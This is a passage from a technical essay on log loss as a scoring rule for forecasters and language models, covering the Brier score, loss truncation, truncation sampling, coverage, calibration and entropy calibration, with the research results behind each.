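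McCutcheon's objection to neutrality doesn't involve tiny probabilities. One forecaster gives 50% to event A, whose true chance is 25%. Another gives 25% to an independent event B, whose true chance is 50%. The Brier score penalizes them equally, with an excess of 0.125 each in the doubled version. Now suppose each also gives the other event its true chance. If the Brier score is applied to the four possible combinations of A and B, the first forecaster's excess is 0.063 and the second's is 0.078, although neither has made a new mistake. Under log loss, their excesses are 0.131 and 0.144 nats, and adding the correct forecasts changes neither. McCutcheon concludes that the Brier score is unacceptable. It seems safer to draw the milder conclusion that the Brier score treats two errors as equal only when the questions are divided up in a particular way, so neutrality is a weak reason to prefer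 it.

### Why only the actual outcome should count

No proper score can keep log loss's simplest feature, that it depends only on the probability given to what happened, and avoid its infinite penalty. The proof that Shuford, Albert and Massengill gave in 1966 is short. Let the score be f(q), where q is the probability given to the actual outcome. If a forecaster moves a small amount of probability from outcome 2 to outcome 1, her expected score changes at the rate p₁f′(q₁) − p₂f′(q₂). If honesty is the best policy, this must be zero when she reports the true probabilities, so

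p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂)

With three or more outcomes, this equation must hold for every pair of positive probabilities that add up to less than 1. The product x f′(x) must therefore be the same for every x, which makes f a multiple of the logarithm. With only two outcomes, p₂ must equal 1 − p₁, and other rules, including the Brier score, also satisfy the equation. McCutcheon proved the result without assuming that f is smooth, as long as a higher probability for the actual outcome always gives a better score.

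Whether this counts in favor of log loss depends on whether a score should ignore the probabilities given to outcomes that didn't happen. McCutcheon argues that it should, using a coin and a die that may both be biased. Someone flips the coin, and rolls the die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a 70% chance, but Amy thinks the die has a one-third chance of showing a six and Beatrice thinks it has a one-half chance. The coin lands heads. The Brier score, summed over the three possible outcomes, is 0.140 for Amy and 0.135 for Beatrice, so Beatrice does better because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled. Log loss gives them the same score because they gave heads the same probability.

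Log loss also agrees with the usual way of weighing evidence. A model's likelihood is the probability it gave to all the data, and its total log loss is the negative logarithm of its likelihood. If one model's total loss is 3 nats lower than another's, it gave the data about 20 times as much probability, and Bayes' rule multiplies the odds in its favor by about 20. With three or more outcomes, any other proper score can give the better score to the model with the lower likelihood. Selten acknowledged the connection with likelihood but still advised against log loss.

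This argument is strongest when one of the models might be true. If every model is too simple and people will use the forecast for one kind of decision, Buja and colleagues' case for a score built around that decision still holds.

### Exam scores and cautious forecasters

Shuford, Albert and Massengill themselves doubted that log loss was practical, since a teacher can hardly give a student a score of minus infinity. Stanford University nevertheless used it in a graduate course on decision analysis. Students gave a probability to each of the four answers to each of 15 multiple-choice questions, and the logarithm of the probability on the right answer determined their score. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, rescored five years of these exams, taken by 1,030 students, with the Brier and spherical scores.

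Over the whole exam, the choice of scoring rule made little difference to the rankings, which had a correlation of 0.991 between log loss and the Brier score. Rankings on single questions changed more. If the Brier score had replaced log loss, a tenth of the students would have dropped in the rankings by about 5% of the class or more on an average question, and by at least 21% on one question. In every year and on every question, some students would have matched or beaten a classmate who had given a higher probability to the right answer. The widest such gap on one question would have involved 28% of the class under the Brier score and 31% under the spherical score.

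Bickel concludes that log loss is the better choice when rankings matter, because students would find these reversals unfair. But the test assumes that the student with the higher probability on the right answer deserves the higher score, and forecasters who want credit for near misses dispute that.

Proper scores reward honesty only if the forecaster cares about the average score. Someone who dislikes risk may distort a forecast to avoid a very bad result. Bickel calculated the best response for forecasters with a standard form of risk aversion, after scaling the rules so that certainty in the right answer scored 1 and equal probabilities for all answers scored 0. In nearly all the cases he considered, the largest distortion was smaller under log loss than under the Brier or spherical score, even though log loss has an unlimited penalty.

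Bickel's equations imply that the forecaster's best response under log loss is to raise each probability to a power below 1 and rescale. This makes her forecast too flat, in the same sense as the earlier tilt. If one point is worth a tenth of her risk tolerance (the scale on which she starts to mind a gamble), the power is 0.87, and a belief of 90% becomes a forecast of 87%. The other rules distorted forecasts less when beliefs were near 0 or 100%, so this result does not answer the complaint at the extremes.

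### The cheapness of poor answers

In machine learning, the complaint is mainly about what a model does to avoid a rare catastrophic score. Suppose that 90% of the data cluster around 0 and 10% around 10, and that each cluster is normally distributed with a variance of 1. If the model can only be a single normal curve, the lowest log loss comes from matching the overall mean and variance, which are 1 and 10. More than half of the samples from this curve fall over 2 units from both centers, where less than 5% of the data lie. The model produces mostly atypical values because log loss would penalize it heavily for leaving out the smaller cluster. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015) showed the same effect in two dimensions in *A Note on the Evaluation of Generative Models*, where two other training objectives gave a normal distribution that fitted one cluster well and ignored the rest.

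A more flexible model could fit both clusters, but it could still carry a great deal of bad output at low cost. Theis and his co-authors took an extreme example from earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre. Take an excellent model of images, p, and a useless one, r, that produces random noise. Combine them so that the mixture draws from p 1% of the time and from r 99% of the time:

q(x) = 0.01 p(x) + 0.99 r(x)

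Since r(x) can't be negative, q(x) is at least 0.01 p(x). The loss on any image is therefore at most

−ln q(x) ≤ −ln p(x) + ln 100

Replacing 99% of a model's output with noise adds at most 4.61 nats (the logarithm of 100) to its log loss per image. For color images of 32 by 32 pixels, that is at most 0.0045 nats per pixel, while the losses of different models could differ by thousands of nats per image. A model that produces almost nothing but noise can therefore have a lower log loss than one whose every image looks reasonable.

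Good samples don't guarantee a low loss either. A program that reproduces stored training images makes convincing pictures but has a very high loss on new images. If that program replaces the noise in the mixture, 99% of the samples look real, and the loss still rises by at most 4.61 nats. Theis and colleagues conclude that sample quality and log loss are largely independent for data with many dimensions.

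The corresponding figure for a text of 1,000 tokens is 0.0046 nats per token. This holds only if the model chooses between good prediction and noise once for the whole text. If it chose again at every token, the extra loss could approach 4.61 nats per token, and any competent training run would remove that loss.

The mixture is also much better at most tasks than its samples suggest. Suppose that the good part of a text model has a loss of 3 nats per token and the noise spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.8. Each token of real text then favors the good part by 7.8 nats. The odds start at 99 to 1 for noise, but they shift to about 25 to 1 for the good part after one token and about 60,000 to 1 after two. Theis and colleagues make this argument for filling in missing pixels and for classifying images. Given part of a real image, the mixture predicts the rest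 almost as well as the good model alone. So the example proves that log loss tolerates bad unprompted samples, but a user who supplies a prompt would rarely get bad output.

### Two remedies: dropping examples and cutting the tail

Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, blamed log loss for the facts that models invent when they summarize news. They sorted 300 headlines from a standard training set by hand and found that 35% contained something that wasn't in the article text given to the model, such as the day of the week. These headlines had an average loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest, and made up more than 80% of those with a loss above 40. To lower its loss on them, a model has to give probability to details that can't be inferred from the text, which leads it to include unsupported details in the summaries it writes.

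Their remedy, loss truncation, stops the model from learning from the worst-predicted examples. The developer first trains the model in the ordinary way, because losses early in training are a poor guide to which examples are bad. The program then keeps a running estimate of how losses are distributed and skips every example whose loss is in the top fraction c.

Kang and Hashimoto justified this with a bound on total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of outcomes. It is 0 if nobody can tell the model's outputs from real ones and 1 if a perfect test exists. Pinsker's inequality limits its square to half the excess log loss, which is no help if the model omits even one possible example and the excess loss is infinite. Their version removes a fraction c of the data before measuring the loss:

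(total variation)² ≤ ½ D(remaining data || model) + 2c + c²

If a model captures 99% of the data perfectly and gives the rest zero probability, its total variation from the data is 0.01. Pinsker's inequality gives no limit on it, while the new bound gives a limit of 0.14. But the headline experiment uses c = 0.6, which makes the bound's 2c + c² term 1.56. Total variation is never above 1, so the bound doesn't restrict it there, and the case for the method in that experiment rests on the results.

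They measured those results with a score called HUSE, which combines human ratings with the model's probabilities to estimate how hard it is to tell generated headlines from real ones. A score of 1 means the best test does no better than chance.

| Training and sampling method | HUSE | Quality | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Log loss, ordinary sampling | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Log loss, top-p sampling | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
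| Log loss, beam search | 0.04 | 0.86 | 0.18 |
| Loss truncation, ordinary sampling | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Loss truncation, most probable samples only | 0.04 | 0.92 | 0.12 |

Truncation raised quality a good deal and the overall score slightly, but reduced diversity somewhat. When the program also kept only its most probable headlines, people rated their faithfulness to the articles at 3.79, compared with 3.63 for human-written headlines and 2.96 for ordinary sampling from the log-loss model. The human-written headlines scored lower than the program's largely because their writers had added facts from elsewhere.

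The method works only if the hardest examples to predict are the bad ones, which was roughly true of these headlines. In a data set where the surprising examples are true reports of unusual events, truncation would delete the examples that log loss is meant to make a model account for.

The other remedy changes how the model generates text rather than how it is trained. Truncation sampling sets the probabilities of the least likely tokens to zero at each step and draws from the rest. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to p, often 0.9 or 0.95. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) explains why this helps by treating a model's prediction as a mixture of the true distribution and a nearly even spread over the whole vocabulary. In this account, the model learns the even spread because it limits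 the log loss when an unexpected token appears, and truncation sampling tries to remove it.

Spreading a little probability evenly over all tokens protects against huge losses on omitted ones and barely raises log loss, but it can do serious harm when the model generates long texts. If the even spread makes up 1% of the probability at each step, the chance of writing 500 tokens without drawing from it is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%. One bad token may also spoil what follows, because the model then has to continue a text unlike any it has seen. Hewitt and colleagues demonstrated this with an n-gram model, which predicts each word from counts of short phrases. With an even spread mixed in, the model wrote normally until it drew a word from outside its counts, and then it produced nonsense.

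Truncation made a large difference to GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. On an automatic measure of resemblance to human text with a maximum of 1, top-p sampling raised the smallest model from 0.589 to 0.878 and the largest from 0.882 to 0.944. But top-p sampling could also remove plausible continuations. GPT-2 gave "Trump" a 96% chance of following "Donald" at the start of a document, so top-p sampling at 0.95 excluded every other continuation, including the surnames of other people called Donald. Hewitt and colleagues proposed a threshold that falls when many continuations are plausible and never removes a token with substantial probability. Judges who compared the ends of long documents preferred this method in 53% of cases and top-p sampling in 40%.

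Both remedies date from a time when models were much less capable, so the figures are weak evidence of how much excess spread current models have. The underlying idea is still in use in Jukić and Titov's measure based on square roots, which also reduces the pressure to raise the probabilities of very unlikely tokens.

### The reply from coverage

Developers now usually train a pretrained model further, or have it produce many answers and keep the best. For these purposes, a missing good answer is worse than an extra bad one, because selection can discard bad answers but can't find an answer that the model never gives. *The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary next-token training is good at preventing such omissions because log loss penalizes them severely.

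They define coverage by comparing the probability p(y|x) that the data distribution gives to a response y to a prompt x with the model's probability q(y|x). For a response drawn from the data,

Cov_N = probability that p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N

Cov_N is the share of real responses whose probability the model understates by a factor of N or more, so a lower value is better, despite the name. It matters for best-of-N selection, in which the model answers N times and a scorer picks the best answer. Chen and colleagues prove that, for a suitable choice of target responses, the method's shortfall is roughly proportional to Cov_N.

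Excess log loss is the average of ln(p/q), while Cov_N is the chance that ln(p/q) is at least ln N. A low average limits that chance:

Cov_N ≤ excess loss / (ln N − 1)

The excess loss is summed over the whole response, so it tends to grow with length. At 0.02 nats per token, a response of 1,000 tokens has an excess of 20 nats. This inequality would then require about e²⁰⁰ attempts to guarantee that Cov_N is below 10%. If coverage were really that poor, selection would be hopeless for long answers.

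Their main theorem gives a much better guarantee. It assumes that the n training examples are independent draws from the data distribution, that the true distribution is among those the model could represent, and that training finds the version with the lowest loss on the examples. Let M(α) be the number of reference models needed so that every possible model is within α of one of them in the logarithm of every probability. Then for any N of at least 8, with probability at least 1 − δ, Cov_N is at most a constant times

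(1/ln N) × min over ε of [ ln M(ε)/n + ε ] + [ ln M(c ln N) + ln(1/δ) ]/n

where c is a fixed constant. The first part depends on a fine-grained count of the possible models, but it shrinks as N grows. The second uses a very coarse count, in which models merge unless their probabilities differ by a large factor. Neither part contains the length of the response directly. For a simple family of language models with a fixed number of adjustable parameters, length enters only through a logarithm, while the excess loss can grow in proportion to it.

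The severity Selten complains about is an advantage in the proof. If a model understates the probability of a training example by a factor of N, its loss on that example is at least ln N higher than the true distribution's. A model that often does this will have a much higher total loss than the true distribution unless it beats the true distribution by a wide margin on the other examples, which is very unlikely. Training therefore rejects such a model, and would do so less firmly if the penalty were bounded.

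The guarantee still allows a model to give some rare responses zero probability. Suppose a response has a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring and the training set has 1,000 examples. There is a 37% chance that the response never appears in the training set, and the best-fitting model then gives it zero probability. The excess loss is then infinite, but Cov_N is only 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas by having small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, find paths through graphs. In one experiment, 94% of the graphs were easy and most of the others followed a rule too hard for the model to learn. As the paths grew from 8 to 24 intermediate steps, the final excess loss rose in proportion, while Cov_N stayed about the same. A model that guesses on the hard graphs gives the right path a smaller probability as the path gets longer, which raises the average loss,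 but the share of graphs on which it guesses doesn't change.

In the other experiment, 90% of the graphs came from one class and 10% from another, and the two classes required opposite choices at two points along the path. The model couldn't distinguish the classes. As training went on, its excess loss kept falling, but coverage first improved and then got worse.

A simplified calculation explains the reversal. A model that gives each class's path 50% has an excess loss of 0.69 nats. A second model that gives the paths 90% and 10%, matching the proportions in the data, has an excess loss of 0.33 nats. With one attempt, the first model finds the right path 50% of the time and the second 82%. With ten attempts, the first succeeds 99.9% of the time and the second 96.5%. The second model is calibrated, and 10% is the correct probability for the rarer path when the class can't be identified. But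 a user who can check ten answers would do better with the first model, despite its higher loss.

Chen and colleagues therefore propose choosing among saved versions of a model by a tournament. The developer compares each version with every rival, counting the test examples to which the rival gave at least N times as much probability, and keeps the version whose highest count is lowest. In the two-class experiment, this selected better models for repeated attempts than choosing the lowest loss did. They also show that plain gradient descent, the step-by-step method behind most training, can give worse coverage for long responses than the theorem guarantees, and that limiting the size of each step fixes this. For a model that learns from another model's probabilities, they propose ignoring the rest of a passage once the accumulated KL divergence exceeds ln N. This resembles loss truncation,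 but it is meant to improve coverage.

The noise mixture does well by this standard. It gives every image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model does, so if the good model is accurate, Cov_N is zero for any N above 100. Someone who can reliably recognize a good image could draw 300 samples and have a 95% chance of getting at least one from the good model, but anyone who takes the first sample gets noise 99 times in 100. Coverage limits bad answers only by requiring that they leave enough probability for good ones, so the reply succeeds only where a later stage can separate the two.

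## The view that log loss exposes every detectable bias

A more ambitious defense of log loss is that any test that can distinguish a model's answers from real ones can also be used to correct the model and lower its loss. If no such correction can lower a model's loss, the model must pass all such tests. Several theorems make this precise, but each has conditions that trained models only partly meet.

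### Excess loss as evidence

Excess loss is the average of ln(p(x)/q(x)), the logarithm of the likelihood ratio between the true probabilities and the forecast. It is therefore the average rate at which evidence builds up against a wrong forecast.

If a coin is fair and a forecaster gives heads a 55% chance, the excess loss is 0.0050 nats a toss. After about 600 tosses, the average evidence reaches 3 nats, or odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the true probability. In about one in ten runs of 600 tosses, though, the coin lands heads so often that the evidence favors the wrong forecast. Reducing that chance to 2% takes about 1,600 tosses. If the forecaster says 52.5% instead, the excess loss is a quarter as large, and the average evidence takes about 2,400 tosses to reach 20 to 1.

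With enough data, even a tiny excess loss amounts to overwhelming evidence. Over a trillion tokens, an excess of a billionth of a nat per token adds up to 1,000 nats.

This evidence favors the true probabilities over the forecast, but nobody knows the true probabilities outside invented examples. In practice, people detect a bias when they find a rival model that lacks it and has a reliably lower loss on new data.

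### What a low log loss implies for other scores

A forecast with a low excess log loss can't do very badly on most other proper scores. Painsky and Wornell (2018), in *Bregman Divergence Bounds and Universality Properties of the Logarithmic Loss*, proved this for yes-or-no events. Their theorem applies to any strictly proper loss that is zero for a forecaster who was certain and right, and that is a smooth, convex function of the forecast for each outcome (convex means that its graph never bends downward). A technical condition also limits how fast the loss can grow as the forecast for the actual outcome approaches zero. For every such loss,

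excess loss ≤ C × excess log loss

where C can be any number above ω(½)/2, and ω is the weight function that shows how much a loss counts errors near each probability.

The proof compares weight functions. Convexity limits how steeply ω can rise as t approaches 0 or 1. It keeps ω(t) at or below ω(½)/(2t) when t is below one half, and at or below ω(½)/(2(1 − t)) when t is above it. The weight function of log loss, 1/(t(1 − t)), is larger than both 1/t and 1/(1 − t), so C times that function exceeds ω(t) everywhere. A loss that gives more weight to every probability has a larger excess for every error.

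For the Brier score, ω is 2 everywhere, so C can be any number above 1, and

(p − q)² ≤ D(p||q)

If the chance of rain is 70% and the forecast is 60%, the squared difference between the two probabilities is 0.010 and the expected excess log loss is 0.022 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, the excess is always at least twice the squared difference, so forecasts with an average excess log loss of 0.0002 nats have a root-mean-square error of at most one percentage point.

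The guarantee holds in only one direction, as Painsky and Wornell showed with 33,134 Australian rain forecasts from April 2016. The forecasts had a respectable average Brier score of 0.0676 but an infinite log loss, because it sometimes rained after a forecast of 0%. Painsky and Wornell adjusted the forecasts with a two-parameter formula fitted to January's data by minimizing log loss. The log loss fell to 0.234, while the Brier score barely changed, to 0.0675. If a forecast of 35% or more counts as a prediction of rain, the share of wrong predictions rose only from 8.98% to 9.01%.

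The theorem leaves out some losses that people care about. The boosting loss is not convex in the forecast, and its weight near zero rises faster than that of log loss, so no constant C works for it. The loss from a single yes-or-no decision isn't smooth, because it jumps when the forecast crosses the decision threshold. Pinsker's inequality still limits the average loss from wrong choices, but only to the square root of half the excess log loss. If a needless precaution has a loss of t and a missed event has a loss of 1 − t, an excess of 0.0002 nats could add up to 0.01 to the average loss. With three or more outcomes, the corresponding theorem covers a narrower family of losses, and for some of them it gives no useful constant.

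The bound on the other loss is also loose for a model too simple to get near the truth, so training that model directly on the other loss may reduce that loss more than minimizing log loss does. The Brier bound limits absolute errors, so it hardly restricts the relative error in a small probability.

### How a test improves the model it catches

Generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn to produce realistic images by competing with a second network that tries to tell their outputs from real images. In *Why GANs are overkill for NLP*, Alvarez-Melis, Garg and Kalai (2022) try to explain why GANs never became popular for text. They argue that ordinary training on log loss is a more direct way to pursue the same goal, because any test that separates a model's text from real text also provides a way to lower the model's loss.

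Let f be a test that gives each output x a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Its advantage a is the average score of the model's outputs minus the average score of the real data, and we can assume that a is positive. (If it is negative, use 1 − f instead.) The correction makes suspicious outputs less likely:

q′(x) = q(x) exp(−a f(x)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(−a f(x)) under q

This is a tilt with λ = −a and u = f. It raises the loss on each real example by a f(x) + ln Z, so the average change in loss is

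a × (average of f in the data) + ln Z

The first term is a cost, because some real examples look suspicious too. But ln Z is negative. Since ln Z ≤ Z − 1, and exp(−r) ≤ 1 − r + r²/2 for positive r,

ln Z ≤ −a × (average of f under the model) + a²/2

The two averages differ by a, so adding the lines gives a change in loss of at most −a² + a²/2, which means the loss falls by at least a²/2.

For example, suppose a stock phrase appears in 12% of a model's answers and 2% of real ones. Let f be 1 if the phrase is present and 0 if not, so that the advantage is 0.10. The correction lowers the model's rate to 11.0% and its loss by 0.0095 nats per answer, which is more than the guaranteed 0.005. Repeating the correction lowers both further. A single stronger tilt, which multiplies the odds of the phrase by 0.15, would match the real rate and lower the loss by 0.070 nats. Braverman, Chen and colleagues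 had already proved the general result, in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019), that the tilt with the lowest log loss gives f the same average under the model as in the data.

Alvarez-Melis and colleagues also proved a converse, that a better model yields a test. Suppose a rival model's loss is lower by Δ, and the two models' probabilities for any output never differ by more than a factor of C. Then the logarithm of the ratio of those probabilities, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, is a test with an advantage of at least Δ/(2 ln C) against the worse model.

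The argument shows that the model with the lowest loss passes every test in a class, as long as training could also have chosen the corrected models. Otherwise, the model can fail even a simple test. Suppose someone models the ages of everyone alive and considers only uniform distributions from 0 to some maximum m. The oldest person at the time of the paper was 119, and any lower maximum would give her age zero probability and make the loss infinite. The lowest loss therefore comes from m = 119, which puts about 17% of humanity at 100 or older. The test "is this person at least 100?" exposes the error, but the corrected distribution isn't uniform, so training can't choose it.

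Neural networks are much more flexible. If a network computes the test, a developer can attach it to the model's final layer, and the combined network computes the corrected distribution. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues conclude that a developer who could build such a test might as well train a larger model from the start.

The correction is impractical for whole texts, however, because Z is an average over every text the model could write. Alvarez-Melis and colleagues therefore consider tests applied to a real passage followed by one more token, either the real one or one drawn from the model. The correction then only has to rescale the next token's probabilities. If such a test has an average advantage of b over texts of N tokens, correcting the model lowers its loss by at least b²/2 per token, or Nb²/2 per text. After a limited number of these corrections, the model passes the available tests.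 But each test includes at most one token of the model's own writing, while people who use a model read whole passages of it.

### Tests on longer passages

The excess loss alone gives a weak guarantee for longer passages. If d is the excess loss per token, Pinsker's inequality implies that a test which reads k tokens of the model's writing after a real passage has an advantage of at most √(kd/2), averaged over starting points.

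| Tokens the test reads | Greatest advantage if excess loss is 0.02 nats per token | Greatest advantage if excess loss is 0.0002 nats per token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 1 (no limit) | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | no limit | 0.32 |

An advantage of 1 means the test never fails, so at 0.02 nats per token the bound doesn't rule out a perfect test on 100-token passages.

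Cao and Vempala (2025), in *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, obtained a stronger result by asking whether the loss can be lowered further, regardless of its current level. They first extended the correction to tests that read k tokens. Passages of k tokens overlap, so the correction can't reweight all of them at once. Instead, it divides the text into consecutive blocks of k tokens, chooses the best of the k possible starting points for the first block, and reweights each block to counter the test. If the test has an advantage of α, this lowers the loss by at least α²/(4k) per token.

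The second part of the proof removes the need to find the test. Suppose a developer trains the best possible network of one size, then the best possible one of a slightly larger size, and the loss falls by less than ε²/(4k) per token. Then no small test has an advantage above ε against the smaller network. If one did, a network of the larger size could contain the smaller network plus the correction, and the loss would have fallen by more.

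The number of large improvements is limited because the loss starts no higher than ln V, where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary, and can't go below zero. At most 4k ln V/ε² steps in size can lower the loss by ε²/(4k) or more. If the developer picks a starting size at random from ten times that many sizes, there is a 90% chance that the network passes every small test. The theorem covers recurrent neural networks, an older design that reads text one token at a time and keeps a running memory. The required network size is of order k²(ℓ + k)/ε⁴, where ℓ is the size of the largest test, and doesn't depend on the length of the document.

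The numbers are far from practical. For tests that read 100 tokens with an advantage of 0.1, the required improvement is 0.000025 nats per token, about 1/900 of the yearly progress of OpenAI's pretrained models before 2026. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, more than 400,000 increases in network size could fail the condition. The proof also assumes that training finds the network with the lowest expected loss for its size, which no known method guarantees. It does not establish how much data this would take.

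Computing time is the biggest obstacle. To work out how a correction to a whole block changes the next token's probabilities, the network in the proof goes through every possible continuation of k tokens, so its running time grows exponentially with k. Cao and Vempala think this is unavoidable for some kinds of text, such as a large number followed by its prime factors. A small program can check the factors by multiplying them and testing that they are prime, but finding them is believed to be infeasible when the number is large enough. A model that runs in a reasonable time will fail that test, and its developer will know what is wrong but be unable to train the error away.

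### Calibration from loss minimization

Calibration can be tested the same way, using the model's own stated probabilities. If it rains on 70% of the days for which a forecaster says 80%, replacing 80% with 70% lowers the average log loss on those days by 0.028 nats. If no rule of the form "when the forecast is v, say w instead" lowers the loss, the forecasts are calibrated. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) note in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that the converse also holds, and that both are true for every strictly proper loss.

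They also proved a version for forecasts that are only nearly calibrated. It allows adjustments that add an amount η to the log-odds of each forecast, where η is between −4 and 4 and changes no faster than the log-odds themselves. Let G be the most by which any such adjustment could lower the average log loss. Let S be the calibration error, defined as the strongest link between the forecasts' errors and any gradually changing function of the log-odds with values from −1 to 1. Then

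2S² ≤ G ≤ 4S

If no gradual adjustment to the forecasts can lower their log loss by more than 0.0002 nats, their calibration error is at most 0.01. Their log loss can still be far above the lowest achievable, as when a forecaster ignores a barometer and gives a 70% chance of rain every day.

Minimizing log loss doesn't guarantee calibration if the model can't make the adjustment that would correct its bias. Błasiok and colleagues give an example with logistic regression, in which the log-odds are a straight-line function of the inputs. Half the cases are "no", with input values spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are "yes", with values spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of "yes" is 0 below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1. Logistic regression can only fit a smooth S-shaped curve, so its forecasts rise steadily through the middle range, where the true probability is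 flat. A constant forecast of 50% would be perfectly calibrated, but the curve has a lower loss.

A deep neural network can represent many more adjustments, because a few extra layers are enough to make one. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that developers of leading models would have added those layers, or trained for longer, if doing so would have noticeably lowered the loss. They call this a heuristic. They proved a narrower result, that a procedure that minimizes loss plus a penalty for complexity gives calibrated forecasts if its models can include the adjustments without increasing the penalty much.

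The loss has to be near its local minimum on new data as well as on the training data. Developers trained earlier image classifiers on small data sets, repeating the same images until the networks fitted the training labels almost perfectly. These networks were badly calibrated on new images, even though their training loss could hardly fall further. Language models see so much text during pretraining, often only once, that their loss is nearly the same on the training data and on similar new text.

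### Calibration of answers in language models

Calibrated probabilities for the next token don't obviously give calibrated answers, because answers with the same meaning can begin with different tokens, as "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" do. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) therefore measured confidence by meaning. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 answers from the model, grouped those that meant the same, and took the largest group's share as the model's confidence. A model is semantically calibrated if this confidence matches its accuracy, so that among questions where the share is 70%, the largest group is right 70% of the time.

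Suppose a model is 70% confident on each of a set of questions and right on 60% of them. A tilt that lowers the probability of every wording of the model's most likely answer would reduce the loss by 0.023 nats per question. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no such tilt, with a strength that depends on the confidence, can lower its loss.

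To explain why training should lead there, Nakkiran and colleagues assume without proof that pretraining finds any correction that is easy for the model to learn. They then need to show when the tilt is easy to learn. A language model writes one token at a time, so it has to start shifting probability away from "Paris" answers with its first word. They proved that a small circuit added to the model can do this if the model can already estimate, at each point in its answer, how likely the answer is to end up in the largest group. The model doesn't need to determine whether that group is right.

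This view leads to testable predictions. Base models, which have had only pretraining, should be calibrated when they answer directly. Calibration may break down after reinforcement learning and similar methods, which don't minimize log loss. It may also break down if the model reasons in writing before it answers, because it often can't predict what it will conclude.

In more than 650 evaluations, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions, the results largely matched:

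| Model and style of answer | Calibration |
| --- | --- |
| Base model, short answer or full sentence | Good in nearly all cases, with no clear effect of model size |
| Base model, written reasoning on mathematics | Poor, with too little confidence |
| Model trained further to follow instructions | Often poor, usually with too much confidence |

Base models that reason in writing have low confidence because their answers vary. On a set of school mathematics problems, the most common of the 50 answers per problem was almost always right, but it often made up only a modest share of them.

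Two smaller experiments support the explanation more directly. The first compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model. The base version and a version trained on example answers with log loss were better calibrated than a third version, which developers had trained further by direct preference optimization, a method that doesn't use a proper scoring rule. In the second, Nakkiran and colleagues tested base models of five sizes with three styles of answer, and trained a small add-on to predict, from the question alone, which answers the model would give. When the add-on predicted the answers well, the model was also well calibrated. Calibration was poor when the models wrote out their reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in full sentences.

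The result covers only the probability of the most common answer. Nakkiran and colleagues say that calibrating the whole distribution would take too large a family of corrections for a model to learn, so their argument doesn't apply to the less likely answers. The result also requires questions like those in the training data, so they wouldn't expect it to hold for TruthfulQA, a set of questions about popular misconceptions.

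### How far trained models meet the conditions

Pretrained models come closest to meeting the condition on data. For new text from the same sources as their training text, the prediction problem is nearly the same as in training, and the calibration results suggest that this extends to ordinary questions. The theorems don't cover unfamiliar kinds of text. The models people use have also had further training with other objectives, and many reason in writing, so they don't meet the conditions under which Nakkiran and colleagues found good calibration.

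Nobody knows how close a model is to the lowest achievable loss, but recent models had clearly not reached it. At the rate OpenAI's pretrained models have improved since early 2026, 1,000 tokens of the company's code give an average of 156 nats of evidence for a new model over one from a year earlier. Comparison with the newer model exposes biases in the older one, and comparison with a later model will presumably expose biases in the newer one. The calibration theorems require only that simple adjustments no longer reduce the loss, which is a weaker condition than reaching the lowest achievable loss. Developers can check this for any particular adjustment by trying it on new data.

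Training does not remove every bias that a simple test can detect, as one such test shows. If a model matched real text, its average uncertainty while writing its own text would about equal its log loss on real text. Braverman and colleagues found that GPT-2's perplexity was 23.7 on real text but climbed to 61.2 on text it wrote itself, a rise from 3.2 to 4.1 nats per token. They proved that raising the probability of each whole text to a single power and rescaling would remove the mismatch and lower the log loss. But rescaling requires a sum over all possible texts, which neither they nor the model could compute exactly.

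Larger models have the same problem. Cao, Valiant and Liang (*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, 2025) tested 19 base models with up to 72 billion parameters on Wikipedia articles, stories and programming problems. Each model continued 5,000 passages from each category for up to 1,024 tokens. The models' uncertainty rose as they wrote, while their loss on the real continuations stayed level or fell slightly. In the newer model families, a tenfold increase in size reduced this mismatch by only about a quarter for articles and stories, and by a little over half for code. In the older families, size made almost no difference for articles and stories.

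Cao and colleagues suggest that rare words and ideas are responsible, because writing one can derail the text that follows, as Hewitt and colleagues showed with their n-gram model. If the frequency of the item ranked i is proportional to 1/i^α, the chance of drawing an item that appeared only once among m training examples is proportional to m^(1/α − 1). For ordinary text, α is close to 1, so the chance hardly falls as the data grow. For code, α is about 1.5, so the chance falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of m.

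Truncation sampling and training a model to follow instructions both make the text more predictable, but they raise the log loss. The largest instruction-trained models in the study produced text that was too predictable. Cao and colleagues proved that a correction can remove the mismatch without raising the loss if it adjusts each token's probability according to how uncertain the rest of the text is likely to be. This requires a second model that can predict the future uncertainty accurately, and they consider the procedure impractical.

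## The view that log loss leaves room for biases that matter

Correcting a detectable bias always lowers the loss, but only slightly if the bias is small. Near the minimum, halving a bias halves its effect but quarters the loss it adds, so a bias that adds too little loss for training to remove can still matter.

### The cost of moving an average

Let u(x) score each possible answer x for some quality, such as how favorable it is to a particular company. Real answers have an average score of μ and a standard deviation of σ. A tilt makes the high-scoring answers more likely:

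q(x) = p(x) exp(λu(x)) / Z, where Z is the average of exp(λu) under p

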